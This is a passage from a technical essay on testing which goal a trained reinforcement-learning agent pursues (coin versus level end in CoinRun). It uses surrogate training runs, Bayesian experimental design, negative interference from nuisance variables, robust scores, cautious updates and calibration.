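A habit can pass the check if the held-out tests are too similar to the reference tests, since runs that take the upper path at one fork may do so at every fork. The held-out tests should therefore include some where the habit and the goal would lead to different behavior, such as a fork with the coin on the lower path. Even then, "take the upper path" can be written as a reward function, so it may be unclear whether it is a habit or a goal. Blocking the entrance to the upper path would help to decide. An agent that looks for another way in is behaving as if it had a goal, while one that keeps walking into the obstacle is following a mechanical rule.

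It would be even better to form the groups without using behaviour on unusual tests. Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022) did this in *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, using the copies of BERT that McCoy and colleagues had fine-tuned with different seeds. They moved the weights in a straight line from one network to another and measured the error on ordinary sentences along the way. The error stayed low between some pairs of networks and rose to form a barrier between others. They clustered the networks by the size of these barriers, and the clusters predicted how the networks handled sentence pairs that swap subject and object. Networks in one cluster mostly ignored word order, while those in the other were sensitive to sentence structure.

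The circularity objection doesn't apply here, because the clusters came from ordinary data and the unusual sentences were used only to check them. But the method may not work for surrogates. All the BERT copies started from the same pre-trained weights. Juneja and colleagues cite earlier work in which networks trained from scratch had barriers between them even when they shared their initial weights, so each surrogate trained from scratch might end up in its own cluster. Networks near the boundary between clusters also behaved a little like those on the other side.

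No choice of held-out tests removes the dependence completely. If two goals would produce the same behaviour on every test the tester has, runs with either goal will fall into one group. The tester should then describe the group only as precisely as the tests allow. For the yellow-line agents, the description might be "goes to objects that show up in the green channel". Some people would say this describes how the agents see and not a goal, but it predicts the same choices either way.

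### When the training reward is the right target

For some questions, the training label is correct by definition. An auditor may want to know whether a company used the reward it disclosed. A developer choosing between two rewards for the next system wants to know what each tends to produce, and can't yet know which goal the next run will learn. For both, the goal a particular run pursues is part of the nuisance variation, so I(R;Y) is the right score and Test 3 is worthless.

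Averaging over seeds can work well for questions about training. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) examines whether a language model's cognitive biases come mainly from its original training or from later fine-tuning. Bias scores varied moderately across three seeds, but their averages correlated strongly with the scores of the original fine-tuned model. The paper concludes that the seed mostly affects the observed scores without substantially changing the underlying biases. If so, the differences between seeds were more like differences in habit than differences in goal.

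The training reward can be hard to recover from behaviour. In *Why2Speak*'s comparison of accuracy and faithfulness rewards, the seed mattered more than the reward, but every run differed significantly from its own controls. An auditor with only one of those runs could have found a clear effect and still drawn the wrong conclusion about the reward.

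## When the surrogates vary differently from the tested system

Averaging over seeds gives the right prediction for a goal only if the surrogates vary in the same way as systems trained like the tested one. The surrogates' broader training may have removed habits that the tested system still has. As the toy model showed, such a mismatch can make a test less informative than it looks. It can also make each new result increase the tester's confidence in the wrong goal.

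### Evidence that favours the wrong goal

If the experimenter is wrong about how a nuisance variable is distributed, observations can move belief away from the truth. *Bayesian Active Learning in the Presence of Nuisance Parameters* (Sloman, Bharti and colleagues, 2023) calls this negative interference. When there is no nuisance variable and the experimenter's model is correct, an observation never lowers the log-probability of the true answer on average.

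Take Test 2 from the earlier example, where the two goals are equally likely and surrogates take the coin in 90% of episodes under the coin goal and 20% under the end goal. Suppose the tested system is after the coin, but real systems with that goal take it in only 30% of episodes, perhaps because they still have a habit of running past things. If the system takes the coin, the probability of the coin goal rises from 50% to 82%. If it doesn't, which happens seven times in ten, the probability falls to 11%. In bits, the log-probability of the true goal rises by 0.71 or falls by 2.17, so the average change is

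$$0.3 \times 0.71 - 0.7 \times 2.17 = -1.31 \text{ bits}.$$

The tester has no warning of this, because the test's marginal EIG computed from the surrogates is still 0.397 bits. With the real rates of 30% and 20%, it would be about 0.01 bits.

Sloman and colleagues split the average change, which they call r*, into two parts. Write Q for how systems with the true goal really behave on the test, P for the tester's overall prediction, and P_true for the tester's prediction under the true goal. Then

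$$r^* = \sum_y Q(y)\log_2\frac{P_{\text{true}}(y)}{P(y)} = \text{KL}(Q\,\|\,P) - \text{KL}(Q\,\|\,P_{\text{true}}),$$

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the measure of distance used earlier for classifiers. KL(Q‖P) measures how badly the overall prediction fits the real behaviour, so we can call it the overall misfit. KL(Q‖P_true) is the true-goal misfit, which measures how badly the surrogates for the right goal fit. In the example, the overall prediction is a 55% chance of taking the coin, which is closer to the real 30% than the coin-goal surrogates' 90% is. The overall misfit is 0.18 bits and the true-goal misfit is 1.49, which gives −1.31 again.

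Smaller mismatches between the surrogates and the tested system also do harm. The average change is negative whenever the real rate is below about 75%. Between about 58% and 75%, the harm is temporary, because the evidence eventually favors the coin goal if the system plays enough episodes. Below about 58%, more episodes lower the coin goal's probability further on average. At a real rate of 30%, a typical record of three coins in ten episodes leaves the coin goal with a probability of about 1 in 23,000.

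### Causes and limits of the harm

Sloman and colleagues prove that r* is at most the prior probability of the wrong answers, multiplied by the misfit of their combined prediction minus the misfit of the right answer's prediction. If the unknown is continuous, the proof requires predictions to change smoothly near the true value, a condition that always holds for a list of separate goals. In the example, the limit is 0.5 × (0.04 − 1.49), or about −0.72 bits. Interference is therefore certain whenever real coin-seeking systems behave more like the end-goal surrogates than like the coin-goal ones.

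They also prove that the harm can be unlimited. This requires that some feature of the true nuisance distribution, such as its average, can be arbitrarily far from what the experimenter assumed, and that the true-goal misfit keeps growing faster than the overall misfit as that distance grows. In their example, a reading is the sum of the target's effect and a nuisance variable's effect. An experimenter who expects a small nuisance effect will attribute a very large reading to the target. For any number of further readings, there is a nuisance effect large enough that those readings can't correct the mistake.

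A yes-or-no test with fixed predictions is safer. If a coin-seeking system never took the coin in Test 2, the tester would still lose only 2.17 bits in the first episode, because the surrogates gave that outcome a 10% chance. Adding half a run to every count, as suggested earlier, keeps the loss limited when all the surrogates agree.

Their last theorem is that if the experimenter's assumptions cause negative interference, mixing in some of the true nuisance distribution reduces a lower bound on the true-goal misfit. The proof has a gap, because when all the predicted outcomes can really occur, as in the coin test, the bound is zero for every mixture and so cannot fall. Mixing still reduces the misfit itself. Because the divergence is convex, mixing in a share α of the true distribution leaves at most 1 − α of the original misfit. In the coin test, a half-and-half mixture predicts a rate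 of 60%, which reduces the true-goal misfit from 1.49 to 0.27 bits and the average loss from 1.31 to 0.23.

### How often it happened in simulations

Sloman and colleagues looked for negative interference in three simulated problems. For each, they drew 10,000 combinations of target and nuisance values from the experimenter's prior and calculated r*.

| Problem | Target | Share with negative interference |
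|---|---|---|
| Linear model | One coefficient, with three nuisance coefficients whose inputs rise and fall together | 42% |
| Preference model | A person's stable preference, inferred from yes-or-no choices | 25% |
| Gaussian process | One of two settings for how quickly an unknown curve varies | 58% |

The experiment used in the linear and preference models was the one with the most expected information about the target, so choosing experiments by that score didn't prevent the problem. The Gaussian-process figure probably contains larger simulation errors. Negative interference was generally milder when the prior had given the true nuisance values more probability.

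These percentages don't measure how often an experimenter's assumptions are wrong, because the values came from the assumed distribution. The simulations show that one system can easily mislead a tester even when the surrogates represent real systems perfectly. In Test 4, this interference occurs because 60% of coin-goal runs and 40% of end-goal runs always take the coin, so 40% of systems have the habit that is more common under the other goal. The test lowers the log-probability of the true goal by 0.32 bits for each of these systems and raises it by 0.26 bits for each of the others, so the average change is still slightly positive. If the surrogates are unrepresentative, the average itself can be negative, as in the 30% example.

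### Testing for the goal or for the habits

Since a better estimate of the nuisance distribution reduces the harm, Sloman and colleagues argue that an experimenter has two objectives, and they give a score for each. The first score, expected target information gain, is the marginal EIG, I(G;Y). The second, expected likelihood information gain, is I(S;Y | G) for a nuisance variable that stays fixed, as a seed does. This is the seed term from the four-test example. In that example, Test 2 gives information only about the goal and Test 3 only about the seed, so a tester with one episode left has to choose between the objectives.

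All three simulated problems had this trade-off. In the preference model, the offers that revealed most about the stable preference revealed nothing about the nuisance variable, because it had no effect on them. In the Gaussian-process problem, the target score was higher for points close to the existing data, while the nuisance score was higher for points far from it.

Pursuing only the target can make the interference worse. In the 30% example, after one ignored coin the tester's overall prediction drops to 28%, close to the real rate, so the overall misfit almost disappears. The true-goal misfit is still 1.49 bits because the tester has learned nothing about the habit. The tester therefore loses an average of 1.49 bits on the next episode, up from 1.31. Sloman and colleagues suggest alternating between the two scores but leave the question of when to switch for future work.

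Their analysis assumes that the experimenter knows how each combination of target and nuisance values behaves, and is wrong only about how common the values are. For a tester, this means every habit of the real systems appears in some surrogate. Suppose 90% of surrogates jump boldly and the rest are timid, while only 30% of real systems are bold. A timid coin-seeker ignores a coin on a high ledge, so the ledge test would mislead the tester. But a preliminary test with a gap to jump would show that the system is timid, and reweighting the surrogates would then lower the ledge test's score. This is also why the tester would run the plain fork before the switching fork. Reweighting won't help if none of the surrogates is timid.

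### Robust scores

Another approach is to score each test under the least favourable assumptions. Go and Isaac (2022), in *Robust Expected Information Gain for Optimal Bayesian Experimental Design Using Ambiguity Sets*, allow the prior to be wrong by up to a chosen distance ε. In their example, a doctor assumes a patient has a 50% chance of having a condition and can choose between two blood tests. The first almost never misses the condition but gives a false alarm for half of the patients without it. The second has a miss rate and a false-alarm rate of about 18.4% each. Both tests give about 0.22 nats (0.31 bits) of information. If the condition is rarer than the doctor assumes, the first test becomes less informative than the second, so a cautious doctor would choose the second.

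Finding the true worst case is difficult, so they keep the overall prediction p(y) fixed and calculate

$$I_\varepsilon = \min_{q:\ \text{KL}(q\|p)\le\varepsilon}\ \sum_g q(g)\,\text{KL}\big(p(y \mid g)\,\|\,p(y)\big).$$

This costs little extra because it reuses the simulations from an ordinary estimate. They give no general rule for choosing ε.

The score protects against a wrong prior over goals, but it treats each goal's prediction as certain. In Test 2, the two divergences in the sum are 0.42 bits for the coin goal and 0.37 for the end goal. The robust score is a weighted average of them, so it can't fall below 0.37 for any ε, even though the test's real value in the 30% example is about 0.01. Go and Isaac give a formula that also allows for errors in the predictions but don't explore it.

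A tester could instead vary the weights of the surrogates within each goal and take the lowest marginal EIG, though nobody appears to have tried this. Suppose nine of ten coin-goal surrogates always take the coin and one never does. If the tester lets that one's weight rise to 70%, the predicted rate of taking the coin falls to 30% and the score falls to 0.01 bits, which would expose the danger. But if every surrogate takes the coin in 90% of episodes, as in Test 2, changing the weights has no effect.

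### Updating more cautiously

A robust score may steer the tester to a safer test, but the tester still has to interpret the result. Abdulsamad, Iqbal and colleagues (2026), in *Maximin Robust Bayesian Experimental Design*, derive a score and an update rule together. They imagine an adversary who can change both the prior and the predictions by a limited amount, and look for the experiment that does best against it. The resulting update raises each prediction to a power α between 0 and 1:

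$$p_\alpha(g \mid y) \propto p(g)\,p(y \mid g)^\alpha.$$

With α = 1 this is Bayes' rule, and smaller values give the evidence less weight. When α is close to 1, the score is roughly the ordinary EIG minus a penalty for variability in the information gain, much like Shen and Huan's.

One of their simulations has a mismatch like the tester's. The experimenter compares success rates in two groups and assumes that each group's rate equals the quantity of interest. Each group actually has its own rate, scattered around that quantity, much as behavior varies between training runs on the same reward. Ordinary Bayesian updating was clearly overconfident. With the best design for each α, the typical error in the estimates fell from 0.106 at α = 1 to 0.071 at α ≈ 0.12, then rose to 0.075 at α ≈ 0.06. The experimenter has to choose α before seeing any data, and Abdulsamad and colleagues call that choice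 subjective.

Barlas, Sloman and Kaski (2025), in *Robust Experimental Design via Generalised Bayesian Inference*, replace the probability of an outcome with a loss function that can give suspicious outcomes less influence. In simulated drug trials, their method did worse than ordinary design when the model was right, because it learned more slowly. But their best loss function often gave the strongest results when the model was wrong. That loss function requires probabilities that change smoothly with the outcome, so it wouldn't work for a record such as "took the coin". Another of their problems, learning someone's preferences between pairs of baskets, didn't meet this condition either, so they used the power rule instead. In the drug trials, however, the power rule's predictions got worse as wrongly modelled data accumulated.

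Tang, Sloman and Kaski (2025), in *Representative, Informative, and De-Amplifying*, study the related problem of using a wrong model to predict outcomes in situations of practical interest. They show that the prediction error depends partly on how well the chosen experiments represent those situations. The ordinary score leaves this out, and they add it to their own. Their result is a good reason to include some ordinary tests if the tester cares about behaviour after release. The evidence for their method is mixed, since Barlas and colleagues found that it did far worse than the alternatives in the wrongly modelled drug trials.

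### Leaving room for other habits

A tester can also widen the predictions by training more varied surrogates, for example by including some with fewer separating levels, or by reserving some probability for habits that no surrogate has. The tester could, for instance, give 80% probability to the surrogates' rates and 20% to some other fixed rate, with every value from 0 to 100% equally likely. The reserve should be the same for both goals. Otherwise, surprising behaviour would count as evidence for the goal with the larger reserve.

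The table compares this with the other updates in Test 2 when the true goal is the coin. The middle columns give the average change in the log-probability of the coin goal after one episode.

| Update | Real rate 30% (bits) | Real rate 90% (bits) | Probability of coin goal after 3 coins in 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayes' rule | −1.31 | +0.42 | 0.004% |
| Power rule, α = 0.5 | −0.52 | +0.30 | 0.7% |
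| 20% reserve | −0.77 | +0.41 | 9% |

The power rule does the least harm in a single episode, but it only slows the move towards the wrong goal. With the reserve, a long record can remove the tester's false certainty, though it doesn't reveal the goal. The probability of the coin goal rises to 24% after 30 coins in 100 episodes and to 46% after 60 in 200, as it becomes clear that neither group of surrogates fits. The reserve also limits how confident a tester can become when the surrogates are right. Nine coins in ten episodes would raise the probability of the coin goal to 95%, compared with more than 99.99% under Bayes' rule.

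### Checking the predictions

The tester can check for behaviour that no surrogate predicted by comparing the system's record with the prediction for each goal. The check would work well if the system took six coins in ten episodes, because a coin-goal surrogate takes six or fewer only 1.3% of the time and an end-goal surrogate takes six or more only 0.6% of the time. The tester should then suspect both groups of surrogates.

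The check fails in the 30% example. An end-goal surrogate takes three or more coins in ten episodes 32% of the time, so the record looks ordinary for the wrong goal. The check depends on the overall misfit, which is small here, but the harm comes from the true-goal misfit. A longer record would help, since an end-goal surrogate takes 30 or more coins in 100 episodes only about 1% of the time. Recording more detail could also help, for example if coin-seekers tend to hesitate when they miss a coin.

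To measure the true-goal misfit, the tester needs to calibrate the test by running it on systems whose goal is already clear and comparing the results with the surrogates' predictions. If the mismatch is large, very few systems may be enough. Suppose one known coin-seeker plays ten episodes, and the tester raises an alarm if it takes the coin in six or fewer. The tester will raise an alarm 99% of the time if the real rate of taking the coin is 30%, but only 1% of the time if it is 90%. If each system instead always or never takes the coin, repeating episodes doesn't help, and the tester needs several systems. With three systems and an alarm when at least two ignore the coin, the tester will catch the mismatch 78% of the time, with a 3% chance of a false alarm.

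The rehearsals described earlier can't replace calibration, because they treat one surrogate as the tested system and predict it from the others. If all the surrogates have lost a habit that the tested system still has, the rehearsals won't reveal the difference.

The calibration systems should have the same kind of training as the tested system. For CoinRun, this may be possible for only one goal. Agents from the original training seem to run to the end of the level, so they could calibrate the prediction for that goal. An agent that reliably pursues the coin would probably need training with moved coins, as the surrogates had, and this might remove the habits that the tester wants to check. Calibration also needs evidence of each system's goal from other tests, because otherwise it would rely on the test being calibrated.

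### Systems that are too costly to retrain

If retraining the tested system is too expensive, the tester can still use robust scores, cautious updates, a reserve for other habits and the check for unexpected behaviour. These methods require only the existing surrogates and some episodes with the tested system. The surrogates may then have to be smaller or less trained than the tested system. These differences add to the possible mismatch and justify a larger reserve.

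Calibration would have to rely on systems that already exist, such as earlier versions of the tested system or related ones from the same developers. A tester with access to the tested system's weights could also train copies of it briefly towards each candidate goal, as Armstrong and colleagues did to make their coin-seeking agent. Such copies vary too little to serve as surrogates, but they are useful for calibration because they start with the tested system's habits. If a copy that clearly seeks the coin on other levels takes it in only 30% of episodes on a test where the surrogates predict 90%, the tester has good reason to distrust the surrogates there. Agreement would be weaker evidence that the surrogates are reliable, since the extra training may have removed the tested system's habits from the copy. Nobody seems to have tried this kind of calibration.
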